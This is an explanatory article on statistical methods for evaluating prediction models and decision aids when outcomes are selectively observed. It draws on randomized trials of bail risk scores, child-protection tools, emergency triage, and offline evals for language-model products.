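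Banks test the software that detects money laundering in a similar way. The software raises an alert when activity on an account passes a threshold, and investigators normally look only at alerts. In below-the-line testing, the bank samples activity that fell just short of the threshold and has investigators review it as if it had raised an alert. If they find suspicious cases, the threshold is probably too high. This sample excludes activity far below the threshold, where a laundering method that the software does not recognise might go unnoticed. A bank that wants to know how much it misses overall has to sample that activity too.

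### Where to spend the checks

The regulator should check the newly chosen sites first, because its choice between the two lists depends only on the sites that are newly chosen or dropped. If it drew 20 sites at random from all 800 that staff left alone, only about two would be on the new model's list.

Checks on the other 720 sites are useful if the regulator also wants to know the model's recall. Each site in a random sample of 20 would represent 36 sites. If inspectors found one violation in the sample, the estimate for all 720 sites would be 36 violations, with an interval from about 1 to 180.

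The chance of a check need not be the same for every case, as long as the analysts record it and no case they want to describe has a chance of zero. Suppose warehouses are a long drive away, so the computer selects each of the 50 newly chosen factories with a chance of 30% and each of the 30 warehouses with a chance of one in six. That comes to 20 checks on average. If inspectors find violations at four factories and one warehouse, the estimate is

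4 / 0.30 + 1 / (1/6) = 13.3 + 6 = 19.3.

When the computer decides on each site separately, the standard error is the square root of the sum, over the violations found, of (1 − π) / π², where π is the site's chance of being checked. The four factories contribute 31 to the sum and the single warehouse contributes 30, so the standard error is about 7.8 and the approximate 95% interval is 4 to 35 violations. Setting low chances reduces travel, but one violation found at a rarely checked kind of site can then dominate the estimate.

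If all checks cost the same, setting each case's chance of a check in proportion to √(m(1 − m)), where m is the predicted chance of a violation, gives the most precise estimate of an average. The square root is 0.5 for a case at 50%, 0.3 at 10% and 0.14 at 2%, so cases whose outcomes are harder to predict get more checks. Ameur and colleagues add a minimum chance for every case and use a first wave of checks to estimate the rates. The gain can be modest: in their simulation, equal chances gave a variance only 7.7% above the ideal, and with 20,000 cases the two-wave method did hardly any better. Factories at 30% and warehouses at 20% would have such similar chances of a check that the regulator might as well make them equal.

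Mansouri's November 2026 paper has a different aim, which is to pin down a model's rare but severe errors at the lowest cost. It ranks each unexamined case by

(range of possible rates × difference in excess loss) / cost of the check.

The range of possible rates comes from an assumed limit on hidden information, as in the bounds on V. Excess loss is the amount by which the prediction error exceeds a chosen threshold. The difference is between the excess loss if the case has the problem and the excess loss if it does not. The invented example below uses squared error as the loss and a threshold of 0.5, and assumes that the odds of a violation at uninspected sites may differ from the predicted odds by a factor of two.

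| Predicted chance of a violation | Possible true rate | Excess loss if violation | Excess loss if none | Days per check | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% to 67% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 20% | 11% to 33% | 0.14 | 0 | 2 | 0.016 |
| 5% | 2.6% to 9.5% | 0.40 | 0 | 1 | 0.028 |

The site with a predicted 5% chance of a violation gets the first visit, because a violation there would mean the model had made a severe error. The site with a predicted 50% chance has the most uncertain outcome, but the model's squared error there is 0.25 either way, so visiting it would not help find severe errors.

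Mansouri tried this on the loans whose repayment he had hidden. With the model and threshold fixed, revealing about 16% of the hidden outcomes in order of score removed a median of 61% of the estimated uncertainty about the worst-predicted 5% of loans, compared with 16% when he revealed the same number at random. When he also retrained the model after each batch, it did slightly better on its worst errors than a model retrained on randomly revealed outcomes, but slightly worse on average (a Brier score of 0.1362 against 0.1347).

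Cases picked from the top of a ranking do not represent those further down, so this method narrows the range without giving an unbiased estimate for the unchecked cases. The range depends on the assumed limit, which a random check does not need. A regulator that wants to focus on top-ranked cases and still get an unbiased estimate could give cases with higher scores a greater chance of being checked, while keeping a minimum chance for all the others.

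### How many outcomes a choice can need

An analyst can compare two models' lists of 200 cases by labelling only the cases that appear on one list but not the other, because the shared cases count equally for both models. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (Kuboyama, 2026) shows that this method can fail when the comparison also takes account of how confident each model was.

Even when two models make the same predictions, choosing between them can depend on the outcomes. Suppose both predict that sites 1 and 2 follow the rules, but model A is more confident about site 1 and model B about site 2. They are equally accurate whatever inspectors find. But if only site 1 has a violation, B is the better model because A was more confident in the wrong prediction, and the reverse is true if only site 2 has one.

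Kuboyama made 108 comparisons on nine datasets, each among four or eight simple models. The models disagreed on about 21% of cases on average. The outcomes of those cases were enough to identify the most accurate model in all 108 comparisons, but were never enough to identify the best model on a measure that penalises confident mistakes more heavily. Proving which model was best on that measure would have taken 56% to 57% of all outcomes on average, even for someone who knew every outcome and could pick the most informative ones. In ten further comparisons between ways of scoring the confidence of image classifiers, the procedure needed 68% to 91% of 10,000 labels. Accepting a winner within 0.0005 of the best reduced this to between 50% and 67%.

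These figures are so high because Kuboyama requires the winner to stay the same whatever the unread labels turn out to be. A random sample can give a probable answer from far fewer labels. But the result suggests that a regulator that wants to know which model orders the whole queue better would need to check all kinds of case, including those that both models put in the same place.

### The price of a check

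The regulator makes the 20 checks in place of 20 inspections at dropped sites, which would have found about three violations. Inspectors found five at the checked sites, about two more than the replaced inspections would have found. If the model had been useless and the checks had found none, the regulator would have missed about three violations a month out of 60. Checks on the other 720 sites would probably find fewer violations, because both the staff and the model rank those sites low.

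Part of the burden of random audits falls on people who have done nothing wrong. In the study by Henderson and colleagues, more than half of the random audits changed the tax due by less than $200, compared with 37% to 38% under the rules that also aimed for revenue. They note that taxpayers may see random audits as unfair, and that an audit can affect how honestly people file afterwards. The IRS defends its programme by saying that better selection formulas spare other honest taxpayers an audit later. That benefit is real, but it goes mostly to people the agency did not examine. To reduce the burden, the agency tries to settle what it can from data it already holds before contacting anyone, and it excludes people it audited in earlier rounds of the programme.

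The objection is stronger when the check is intrusive. A child welfare agency that investigated randomly chosen families to collect data would frighten many of them. A company that had staff read a random sample of unflagged conversations would expose private messages from people who had given no cause for concern. Removing names and drawing small samples reduce the harm but do not eliminate it.

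Some random checks would be unethical however few cases they included. Doctors cannot send healthy-looking patients for an invasive heart examination just to complete a dataset, and a court cannot release defendants by lottery when a judge believes they will hurt someone. A hospital cannot overrule a family's decision to end life support to learn whether the patient would have recovered. A lender can make loans at random, as the Spanish loans showed, but most of those borrowers fell behind on repayments, which hurt them as well as the lender.

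An organisation can sometimes limit random checks to cases where its staff regard either decision as acceptable. It then needs bounds on the outcomes of the cases it excludes. Suppose the regulator cannot check 10 of the 80 newly chosen sites. If it randomly checks 20 of the other 70 and finds 5 violations, its estimate for those 70 is 17.5. The 10 excluded sites could add between 0 and 10 violations, so the estimate of V becomes a range from 17.5 to 27.5, before allowing for chance.

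A regulator that wants to prevent injuries can also use the draw to estimate how much inspections reduce them at the newly chosen sites. It inspects 20 of these sites at random and leaves the other 60 alone, then compares the two groups' injury rates the following year. The dropped sites allow the same comparison, except that the randomly chosen sites are skipped and the rest are inspected. However, in the earlier example, inspecting all 80 newly chosen sites reduced injuries only from 32 to 28, and chance differences between groups of 20 and 60 sites would easily hide an effect of that size.

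## What a randomised live trial can settle

From random checks, the regulator would learn how many violations inspectors find at the sites the new model adds, but not how officers respond to the model's scores. Officers might ignore the scores, follow them even when a frightened caller gave good reason not to, or order so many extra inspections that inspectors fall behind. If the aim is to prevent injuries, the regulator also needs to know whether the visits prompted by the advice prevent any. A live trial can measure all of this because the advice affects real decisions and a computer randomly picks which cases get it.

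The regulator could let officers decide alone, as they do now, show them the model's score before they decide, or let the model pick the 200 sites itself. A trial usually covers only the first two options, because the law or ordinary caution often requires a person to make the final decision. Analysts can still run the model on past reports to see which sites it would have picked alone, which they can't do with officers.

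In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) work out what such a trial shows about each of the three systems when outcomes are selectively recorded.

### Why the unknown violations cancel

Suppose a computer randomly splits the month's 1,000 reports in half. Officers see the model's scores for one half only, and the regulator reserves 100 inspections for each half. The results for the half with visible scores are invented.

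| | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 500 | 500 |
| Sites inspected | 100 | 100 |
| Violations found | 30 | 36 |
| Inspections that found nothing | 70 | 64 |

Officers can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is an inspection that finds nothing, and a miss is a violation at a site that nobody visits. The records show the false alarms but not the misses. If each half contains N violations, then

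errors without advice = 70 + (N − 30) = N + 40

errors with advice = 64 + (N − 36) = N + 28.

The advice prevented 12 errors, or 2.4 for every 100 reports, whatever N is. If N is 60, errors fell from 100 to 88, and if N is 160, they fell from 200 to 188. The regulator can therefore calculate the difference between the two error rates without knowing either rate. Random assignment justifies using the same N for both halves, apart from chance differences that shrink as the trial grows.

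A missed violation may matter more than a wasted visit. If c is the cost of a false alarm relative to a miss, then

change in cost = c × change in false alarms − change in violations found.

Here the change is −6c − 6, so the advice helps at any value of c. If officers with the advice had instead ordered 120 inspections to find the same 36 violations, false alarms would have risen from 70 to 84. The change would then be 14c − 6, so the advice would be worth having only if a false alarm were less than about 43% as bad as a miss.

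### One judge in Dane County

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied this to their own trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing there, the judge either releases an arrested person on a signature bond, which is a promise to return, or requires cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment uses age and criminal history to rate the risks that the person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A fixed formula turns these ratings into a recommendation. The trial randomised whether the judge saw the recommendation in each case.

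The analysis covers 1,891 first arrests. In an earlier version of the paper, which has the same title, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) give the number of cases for each combination of decision and recommendation.

| Judge's decision | Recommendation | Judge did not see it | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | 510 (54.1%) | 543 (57.3%) |
| Release | Cash bail | 195 (20.7%) | 162 (17.1%) |
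| Cash bail | Release | 89 (9.4%) | 70 (7.4%) |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 (15.8%) | 173 (18.2%) |

The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 69.9% of cases when the judge had not seen it and in 75.5% when the judge had. The difference is about 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0, so the advice changed some decisions.

To find out whether the judge's decisions improved, the researchers had to apply the algebra in reverse, because in a bail court release reveals the outcome and cash bail hides it. Some people pay the bail and go free, but their behaviour with money at stake doesn't show how they would have behaved without it. A miss is the release of someone who is then arrested again, and a false alarm is cash bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble. The two groups should contain the same share of people who would stay out of trouble if released,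 so each additional one the judge releases means one fewer false alarm. The 2025 article prints this step with the sign reversed, but its theorem is correct.

D'Amour shows that a court needs only two figures from each group, the share of people released and the share released and then arrested again:

change in cost = (1 + c) × change in share released and arrested again − c × change in share released.

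The judge released 705 people in each group, 74.8% of those without the recommendation and 74.4% of those with it. Because the release rates were so close, the result depended almost entirely on whether fewer of the released people were arrested again. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the overall error rate, misses or false alarms. The decisions that moved towards the recommendation were apparently no better than the ones they replaced, although a court that measured only agreement would have thought the advice was working.

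D'Amour's formula also makes it easier to discuss who bears the loss from each error. A lender loses money when it approves someone who defaults, but when it refuses someone who would have repaid, most of the loss falls on the applicant and never appears in the lender's accounts. The value of c determines how much the loss from a mistaken refusal counts.

### Limits on the model alone

When the model decides alone, the unknown numbers no longer cancel. Consider the half of the regulator's reports that officers handled without advice. The model would inspect 100 of those sites, and inspectors visited 60 of them. At each of the other 40, the model corrects a miss if there is a violation and adds a false alarm if there isn't. The two possibilities differ by 1 + c, so the range for the difference in cost between the model and the officers has

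width = (1 + c) × share of cases in which the person withheld the revealing decision and the model would not.

For the regulator, that share is 40 out of 500, or 8%, so the width at equal costs is 16 percentage points. In Dane County, the judge demanded cash bail when following the score would have meant release in 9.4% of all the cases without advice, so the width at equal costs is 2 × 9.4 = 18.8 points. Past records would give the same worst-case bounds without a trial.

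The second group in the trial narrows the range. The table shows only the reports that the model would inspect.

| Reports on the model's list | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 100 | 100 |
| Sites inspected | 60 | 64 |
| Violations found | 24 | 30 |
| Inspections that found nothing | 36 | 34 |
| Possible number of violations | 24 to 64 | 30 to 66 |

As in the earlier comparison of two officers, both lists should contain about the same number of violations. That number is at least 30, based on the advised half, and at most 64, because at least 36 sites on the unadvised half's list have none. This range is narrower than either half gives separately. The model alone would therefore find at least as many violations as the officers alone, who found 30, but it might find fewer than officers with its advice, who found 36.

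Ben-Michael and colleagues prove that no method can narrow the range further without extra assumptions or more information about the cases. This is because each report goes to only one half, so the analysts can't tell how many of the violations found in one half would also have been found by officers in the other. D'Amour notes that combining the groups gives a narrower range than the comparison with a single lenient decision-maker proposed in *The Selective Labels Problem*.

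In Dane County, the judge released more of the people recommended for release when the recommendation was visible. That alone reduces the width from 18.8 points to about 14.

A wide range can still settle a narrower question, such as whether following the score alone would lead to needless bail more often than the judge's decisions did. In the group without advice, the judge's decision differed from the score's recommendation for 284 people. The judge released 195 for whom the score recommended bail, so their behaviour after release is known. The other 89 were bailed against the score's recommendation, and how they would have behaved if released is unknown. Even if bail was needless for all 89, following the score would have produced more needless bail as long as fewer than 106 of the 195 were arrested again. 106 is 54% of the 195, and only 25% of people in the whole trial were arrested again.

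The full analysis found that the score alone would lead to substantially more needless bail than the judge, while the difference in misses was generally not significant. The researchers also compared the two on both kinds of error together, counting a needless bail as anywhere from 0.01 to 100 times as bad as releasing someone who is arrested again. The judge was clearly better at ratios of 1.78 and above, and neither was clearly better at lower ratios.

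The same data can test models that were not part of the trial. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave the facts behind the score to Llama 3, an open language model that is now well out of date, and asked it to choose between release and bail. It also would have imposed far more needless bail than the judge. This is little evidence about current models, but a court could test one on the same cases without running another trial.

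The researchers present these findings as an illustration because they come from interim data covering about 40% of the trial's cases. They also define an error only by what a person would do if released, not by whether bail would have prevented the crime, so imposing bail on someone who would have offended either way counts as a correct decision. A trial has to compare harm directly to show which decisions prevent it.

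### When cases compete for the same inspectors

The calculations require the advice to affect the outcome only through the decision. In court, this condition fails if the judge tells people their scores and they behave differently as a result. For the regulator, it fails if inspectors search a site more thoroughly because they know the model gave it a high score. The regulator can prevent this by keeping the scores from the inspectors.

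The advice given in one case of the trial must also not affect another case. A judge who sees many scores might pick up the scoring system's approach and apply it to cases without a score. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first arrests to make this less likely.

Fixed capacity creates a more direct link between cases. Suppose both halves drew on the same 200 inspections, instead of the regulator reserving 100 for each. High scores alarm the officers, so they order 120 inspections in the advised half and find 34 violations. That leaves 80 inspections for the other half, where officers find 26. The advice seems to have helped officers find eight more violations, but the total is 60, the same as before. If the regulator then gave every officer the scores, there would be no unadvised half to take inspections from, and the apparent gain would vanish.

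Reserving inspections for each half stops one half from taking the other's. Reports within a half still compete, since a site in 101st place misses out only because 100 others rank higher. *Improved Policy Evaluation for Randomized Trials of Algorithmic Resource Allocation* (Mate, Wilder and colleagues, 2023) explains that when a rule shares out a limited resource, the whole group provides only one observation of how well the rule works, whereas each patient in an ordinary drug trial provides a separate observation of the drug's effect. Results can therefore be noisy even in a large trial. Many people would also get the same treatment under either rule, and chance variation in their outcomes adds noise unrelated to the choice between rules.

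The researchers' remedy is to reshuffle the groups on paper after the trial. Suppose one model ranks the first half of the reports and another ranks the second, and inspectors visit a factory from the first half and a warehouse from the second. If both sites would still have made the top 100 after changing places, swapping them would not have changed any inspections, so the analysts already know how that alternative trial would have turned out. Averaging over all such swaps keeps the estimate unbiased and makes it less noisy. In the researchers' experiments, this reduced the error by up to about 70%. The analysts must be able to rerun both rules after each swap, so the method suits a comparison between two models better than one involving officers' judgement.

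### Child-protection teams with a risk score

A trial in an American child-protection agency shows how much a test on past records can leave out. In the trial, which had a sample of 4,681, Grimon and Mills (2025, *Better Together?*) gave teams of social workers access to a risk score for randomly selected families reported to the agency's hotline.

Three or four teams of about five people met each weekday morning to review the latest reports. They had only minutes to decide whether to send an investigator to a family, and sent one for about 30% of reports. About 170 workers took part in the trial, whereas the Dane County results come from one judge. For the selected families, the team could open a tool that rated each child from 1 to 20 based on the predicted chance that the authorities would place the child in foster care within two years. The tool drew on past child welfare records that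 the workers could already look up. Teams didn't have to use the tool or follow its ratings, but they consulted it in at least 73% of decisions.

The researchers measured harm using hospital records from across the state. Hospitals record a child's injury whether or not an investigator has visited the family, so the researchers could compare the two groups directly. Children in the group with the tool had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. An earlier version of Grimon and Mills reported a 29% reduction. Such admissions are uncommon, so either figure must be based on a fairly small number of children, and the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

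The overall rate of investigation was the same in both groups. The improvement therefore came from choosing different families to investigate, and there is no sign that one group took investigators away from the other. But the same workers handled families with and without scores, and may have applied what they learned from the tool to those without. That would make the measured effect too small.

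Teams with the tool shifted investigations towards children who later came to harm and away from those in better health. They were no more likely than teams without it to investigate children with high scores, so they were not simply following the score. Notes from the meetings suggest that teams with the tool talked more about information the score did not contain, such as who lived in the home and what had changed recently. The gains were largest in complicated cases. Grimon and Mills think the score may have saved teams the work of piecing together a family's history, leaving them more attention for the new allegation.

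Testing the score against past foster-care placements could not have shown any of this in advance, because the test would have measured only how well the score predicts placements. Random checks of high-scoring families would not have shown it either, since the teams did not investigate more of those families.

For legal and practical reasons, the trial could not include an arm in which the algorithm decided alone. Grimon and Mills used bounds and other estimates to judge how the algorithm would have done, and concluded that teams with the tool would probably have outperformed it. That conclusion requires more assumptions than the comparison between the two randomised groups.

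The effects on different groups of children are less certain. Gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income were about half as large with the tool, but these changes were not statistically significant. Without the tool, teams investigated Black children at much higher rates than other children, even after accounting for risk. With it, they investigated fewer of the Black children who had low scores. The researchers could not detect a corresponding rise in harm, but Black children made up only 4% of the sample.

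Staff elsewhere reacted differently to a similar tool. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised evaluation with 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. Supervisors given the score arranged more services and foster-care placements for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the rest. Later reports of maltreatment fell. Part of that fall may result directly from the placements, since people have fewer occasions to report parents whose child has left home. Both trials found benefits, but through different changes in what staff did, so an agency can't assume that its own staff will respond to a score as either group did.

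Grimon and Mills also mention a trial of a comparable tool at a third agency. It found slightly shorter team discussions and some change in how often staff investigated. The pandemic disrupted the trial, leaving it too small to detect effects on the children.

### Few live tests in emergency departments

Researchers have built many models to help emergency departments decide which patients to see first, but have tested most of them only on past records. *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour, Sami and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 27 comparative studies of AI and other digital triage published between 2010 and 2025. Only one was a randomised trial, and it tested telephone triage, without an AI model, for people seeking same-day appointments with a family doctor.

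The review included a study that compared results at several hospitals before and after they introduced an AI model. It had no comparison hospitals without the model, so any difference could have come from something else that changed at the same time, such as staffing or the mix of patients. Ashour and colleagues rated the study's risk of bias as serious.

In four studies using past records, models predicted which adult patients would need critical care or deteriorate with an average AUROC of 0.874, compared with 0.74 to 0.80 for conventional triage. But many of the patients the models ranked highly may have been ones nurses would have recognised as seriously ill anyway. A higher AUROC also doesn't show that any patient got treatment sooner.

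Ashour and colleagues projected that better rankings could mean 12 to 38 fewer missed cases of critical illness and 45 to 120 more false alarms for every 10,000 visits. These figures depend on assumptions about how common critical illness is and where a hospital sets its threshold. They do not account for how staff would cope with the extra alarms. If false alarms delay care for other patients, some of the benefit could be lost, and only a trial in a working department would show how much.

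Live evidence is scarce. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence–Based Nursing Interventions for Chronic Illness Care*, a review of reviews, lists a 2025 review by Yi and others that looked only for prospective studies of AI in emergency triage. Yi and others found seven studies, five of them randomised, with between 146 and 17,072 patients each.

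## How long a live trial must run

The number of cases a live trial needs depends mainly on how often the two systems disagree and how much the outcomes differ in those cases.

Suppose inspectors would find violations at 25% of the newly chosen sites and 15% of the dropped ones. The new model's list would then contain 48 + 20 = 68 violations, a hit rate of 34% against 30% for current practice. A standard formula, used by Elzner, Pepić and colleagues (2025), in *Sample size recalculation based on the overall success rate*, gives the number of cases each arm of a trial needs to tell two rates, p1 and p2, apart:

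n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2))]² / (p1 − p2)².

Here p̄ is the average of the two rates. The 1.96 sets a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none. The 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance, called its power, of detecting a real difference of the assumed size.

The obvious design splits all of each month's reports at random between the two systems, so each controls 100 inspections a month. According to the formula, telling 34% from 30% requires about 2,130 inspections per arm, or about 21 months.

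### Randomising only the disputed cases

In that design, 60 of each arm's 100 inspections go to shared reports, which dilute a difference of ten percentage points to four.

The regulator can instead randomise only the disputed reports, which are those newly chosen or dropped. Inspectors visit all 120 shared sites as usual, and a computer randomly picks 40 of the 80 newly chosen sites and 40 of the 80 dropped ones for the other 80 inspections. The trial then compares 25% with 15% and needs 250 inspections per arm, which take just over six months at 40 a month. The saving is larger when the two lists are more alike, as the last two rows show.

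| Reports swapped each month | Cases randomised | Rates compared | Inspections per arm | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | All | 34% and 30% | 2,134 | 21 months |
| 80 | Disputed only | 25% and 15% | 250 | 6 months |
| 20 | All | 31% and 30% | 33,300 | Nearly 28 years |
| 20 | Disputed only | 25% and 15% | 250 | 25 months |

*Comparing diagnostic tests and biomarkers* proposes the name "randomised discordance trial" for the medical version. Every patient has both tests, and only those with conflicting results enter the comparison. In one example, the design had to recruit just over a quarter as many people as a conventional trial.

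A trial may still have to test many people to find enough conflicting results. Elzner and colleagues consider a hypothetical trial of two tests for blocked fallopian tubes. They assume that the tests disagree for 8.4% of women, and that 58% of those women have a baby if doctors follow one test and 48% if they follow the other. The trial would need 780 women with conflicting results, so about 9,286 women would have to take both tests.

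A regulator that has already split all its reports can get the same saving from the analysis. Jeunen (2026), in *Accelerating A/B-Tests with Counterfactual Estimation*, proves that an estimate which gives less weight to cases the two systems treat alike is never noisier than the ordinary comparison, and is usually less noisy. The evidence on how much time this saves comes only from simulations. The reshuffling method of Mate and colleagues also makes use of the cases treated alike. In their simulations of tuberculosis patients, one reshuffled trial was as precise as 2 to 13 ordinary ones.

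For all these methods, the analysts must know what both systems would have done with each case. They can run the model on any report, but officers must judge every report before the computer assigns it. *Diagnostic randomized controlled trials* warns that staff who know a case is disputed may treat it differently, so the regulator should not tell inspectors which cases are disputed, just as it should not tell them which checks are random.

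The rates of 25% and 15% are also guesses. If the newly chosen sites have a rate of 20%, the trial needs about 905 inspections per arm, which would take nearly two years. The regulator should therefore base the calculation on the smallest gain that would justify switching, which may be less than the gain it hopes for. By the same formula, a trial the size of Dane County's could reliably detect a change in a 25% re-arrest rate only if the change was about 5.6 percentage points or more.

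Injuries would take much longer to compare than violations. In the earlier example, the 160 disputed sites had 44 injuries a year under current practice and 48 under the new model. If no site has more than one injury, the rates are 27.5% and 30%. Each arm would need about 5,140 disputed reports and receive 80 a month, so enrolment would take more than five years. The regulator would then have to wait another year for the last injuries to occur.

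### Why a large enough trial can still be too short

A national agency might collect 250 inspections per arm in a fortnight. That would be enough to rule out luck, but the result might hold only for that fortnight.

Caseloads change with the seasons. Random assignment exposes both systems to the same seasonal conditions, so the comparison is fair for the months it covers, but the difference between the systems may vary over the year. Suppose many of the newly chosen reports concern building sites where inspectors find violations on 35% of summer visits and 15% of winter ones, while the rate at the dropped sites is 15% all year. A winter trial would show no advantage for the new choices, and a summer trial would show twice their average advantage for the year. Chicago's test of its restaurant model covered only September and October, so it missed the summer peak in food-temperature violations.

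Staff also need time to learn how to use a model's scores. They may ignore the scores for a month and then trust them too much. If the trial tests the scores as advice to staff, the regulator should compare the early months with the later ones, and may decide beforehand to leave out an initial period.

Employers adapt more slowly. Once warehouse owners hear that inspectors are visiting more warehouses, some will fix hazards before anyone arrives. This lowers the model's hit rate, but it is a sign that the model is working. Kannan and colleagues similarly point out that a rising hit rate in restaurant inspections means both that inspectors are finding violations and that inspections are failing to prevent them. Hit rates could also fall because employers have learned how to keep their scores low.

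A trial that randomises individual reports can't measure how owners adapt to the new targeting, because an owner who hears about it doesn't know which arm a future report will fall into. The regulator would have to assign whole districts to one system or the other and wait for owners to hear about the change.

A trial can be impractical when the outcome is severe but rare. Suppose that in a given year a worker dies at 2 in every 1,000 disputed sites under one system and at 1 in every 1,000 under the other. Even to detect this halving of deaths, the trial would need about 23,500 disputed sites per arm according to the formula, which would take more than 24 years at 80 a month.

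### Early substitutes for late outcomes

An organisation that cannot wait for a late outcome may use an early one to predict it. Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020), in *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, tested this at *The Boston Globe*. The newspaper wanted to know which digital subscribers to offer a discount to raise revenue over several years. In August 2018 it cut the weekly price from $6.93 to $4.99 for eight weeks for 806 of about 45,000 subscribers. It chose them at random but gave those likely to cancel a higher chance of being chosen.

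The researchers combined several early measurements into what statisticians call a surrogate index. Let S be a subscriber's payments and reading in the first six months, and X the facts known beforehand. Then

index = average long-term revenue, in past records, of subscribers with the same S and X.

They used this prediction in place of the revenue they had not yet seen. The method assumes surrogacy and comparability. Surrogacy means that, among subscribers with the same S and X, whether they received the discount is unrelated to later revenue. This holds if the discount affects later revenue only through the early behaviour in S. Comparability means that early behaviour predicts later revenue in the same way in the experiment as in the past records.

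The regulator could use hazards fixed within two months as an early sign of fewer injuries. Suppose that in past records 15% of sites that fixed their hazards had an injury in the following year, compared with 35% of the rest. If 60% of sites in one arm and 50% in the other fix their hazards, the predicted injury rates are 23% and 25%.

Surrogacy fails if inspections also prevent injuries in other ways, for example by persuading a manager to slow down the production line. Comparability fails if the owners who used to fix hazards promptly were generally careful people. An inspector can make a careless owner fit a guard without making him careful, so the true benefit would be smaller than the records suggest.

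Yang and colleagues prove that the index has to meet a weaker condition for choosing whom to treat than for measuring the size of the benefit. It only has to identify the better action for each kind of person, and its estimate of how much better that action is can be wrong.

After 18 months, they compared the index with actual revenue. An index based on the first month gave a clearly different estimate of the discount's effect than actual revenue did, presumably because the discount lasted eight weeks and nobody had yet gone back to full price. Indices based on two months or more gave estimates that matched those from actual revenue to within chance. Targeting rules based on these longer indices earned more than offering no discounts, but rules that maximised revenue over the first one to six months did not earn detectably more.

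The rule based on the six-month index earned $8 less per subscriber than a rule based on the real 18-month revenue, with a 95% interval from $24 less to $5 more, so using the index may lead to a modest loss. This result comes only from discounts at one newspaper, so another organisation would have to wait for its own late outcomes at least once before relying on a substitute.

### Looking at the results before the end

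Managers rarely want to wait six months before looking at the results, but stopping at the first significant result makes a false alarm more likely, as it does with random checks. With five equally spaced looks, each using the usual 5% threshold, the chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 14%.

Fixing a stopping rule in advance prevents this. The simplest rule divides the 5% equally, so the result at each of five looks must meet a 1% threshold. The regulator would then need up to 373 inspections per arm instead of 250, which would take more than nine months, though it could stop earlier if the difference were large. Rules that require very strong evidence at early looks and weaker evidence at later ones add much less to the maximum length.

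For continuous checking, Ameur and colleagues used a method that works like a series of bets. For each possible violation rate, the analysts start with one unit of imaginary money and bet against that rate as each new case arrives. If the rate is correct, the bets are fair, and the chance that the money ever grows twentyfold is at most 5%. The analysts can therefore rule out a rate as soon as the money reaches 20 units, however often they check.

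Stopping a trial early because it seems to show no effect is also risky. The MASAI trial in Sweden compared standard reading of breast X-rays with reading supported by AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that a planned interim analysis of the first 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, just short of statistical significance (P = 0.052). The researchers treated this only as evidence that detection had not fallen, and continued the trial. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives the later figures as 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without, a 29% increase.

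Some checks of the data during a trial are harmless. Elzner and colleagues propose recalculating the trial's size partway through from the overall success rate, without separating the arms, and in their simulations this kept false alarms under control. Suppose the regulator's analysts expected 20% of all the disputed sites inspected to have violations, but after three months they find that 28% did. To detect the same ten-point difference, they now need about 315 inspections per arm, or eight months. They can extend the trial without knowing which system is ahead.

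### Releasing changes on offline tests alone

A company that alters its product every week cannot run a long trial of each change. Developers of products built on language models often rely on offline tests, in which the old and new versions answer the same set of tasks and a grader, usually another language model, scores the answers. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, asks when such a test is enough to release a change without a live experiment on users. (Developers call these offline tests "evals".)

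The company needs to know whether past changes that raised the offline score also helped users. Agreement between the grader and human judges does not show this. The company can learn it only from a set of similar past changes, each tested both offline and live. Measurement error in both results hides part of the relationship between them, so Schultzberg subtracts the known error before estimating that relationship.

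The resulting rule has two thresholds. The company releases a change if the offline gain is above the upper one, abandons it if the gain is below the lower one, and runs a live experiment if it is in between. In Schultzberg's example, a customer-support agent, the expected change in the share of problems it resolves is

0.05 + 0.093 × (offline gain − 0.5),

in percentage points, and actual effects vary around this with a standard deviation of 0.216. An offline gain of 2.94 points predicts a live gain of 0.277, which is 1.28 standard deviations above zero. The chance that the true effect is zero or negative is then 10%. If the company accepts a 10% risk, it releases changes that gain at least 2.94 points and abandons those that lose 3.02 or more. This settles about 20% of changes, and the other 80% still need a live experiment.

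The guarantee is that each released change has at most the chosen risk of not helping users. It holds exactly only if effects follow a normal distribution, the company knows the true relationship, and the new change is of the same kind as the past ones. When the relationship was estimated from 200 simulated past changes and the limit was 5%, the share of releases that did not help averaged 3.0%, but it exceeded the limit in 13% of simulated histories. A biased grader can also make a real gain look like a loss. In one example, a grader recognised good answers from the new version three percentage points less often, and a real gain of 2 points was measured as a loss of 0.25.

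Schultzberg tried the rule on 183 experiments with headlines from the website Upworthy. A language model rated how informative each headline was, and the live outcome was how many readers clicked. The ratings explained only about 2% of the variation in the effects on clicks, so the rule set the release threshold at 134 points, when the largest possible gain was 100. Every headline would therefore have gone to a live experiment.

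Once a company adopts the rule, it stops collecting live results for the changes it releases directly. If developers learn to raise the offline score without helping users, the remaining experiments may look normal. In Schultzberg's simulation of this, 31% of released changes failed to help users, three times the promised limit. Monitoring the remaining experiments detected the problem in only 1.7% of runs. When the company also ran live experiments on a random 40% of the changes it would have released directly, it detected the problem in 96% of runs.

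Schultzberg contrasts this with selective labels, where unrecorded information influences the choice of cases. Here, the offline score alone determines which changes get a live experiment, and the company has that score for every change. Ignorability therefore holds, and the company can estimate the relationship from the changes in the middle if its statistical model is correct. But there is no overlap, so the company cannot check whether the relationship still holds above the upper threshold without running random live tests there.

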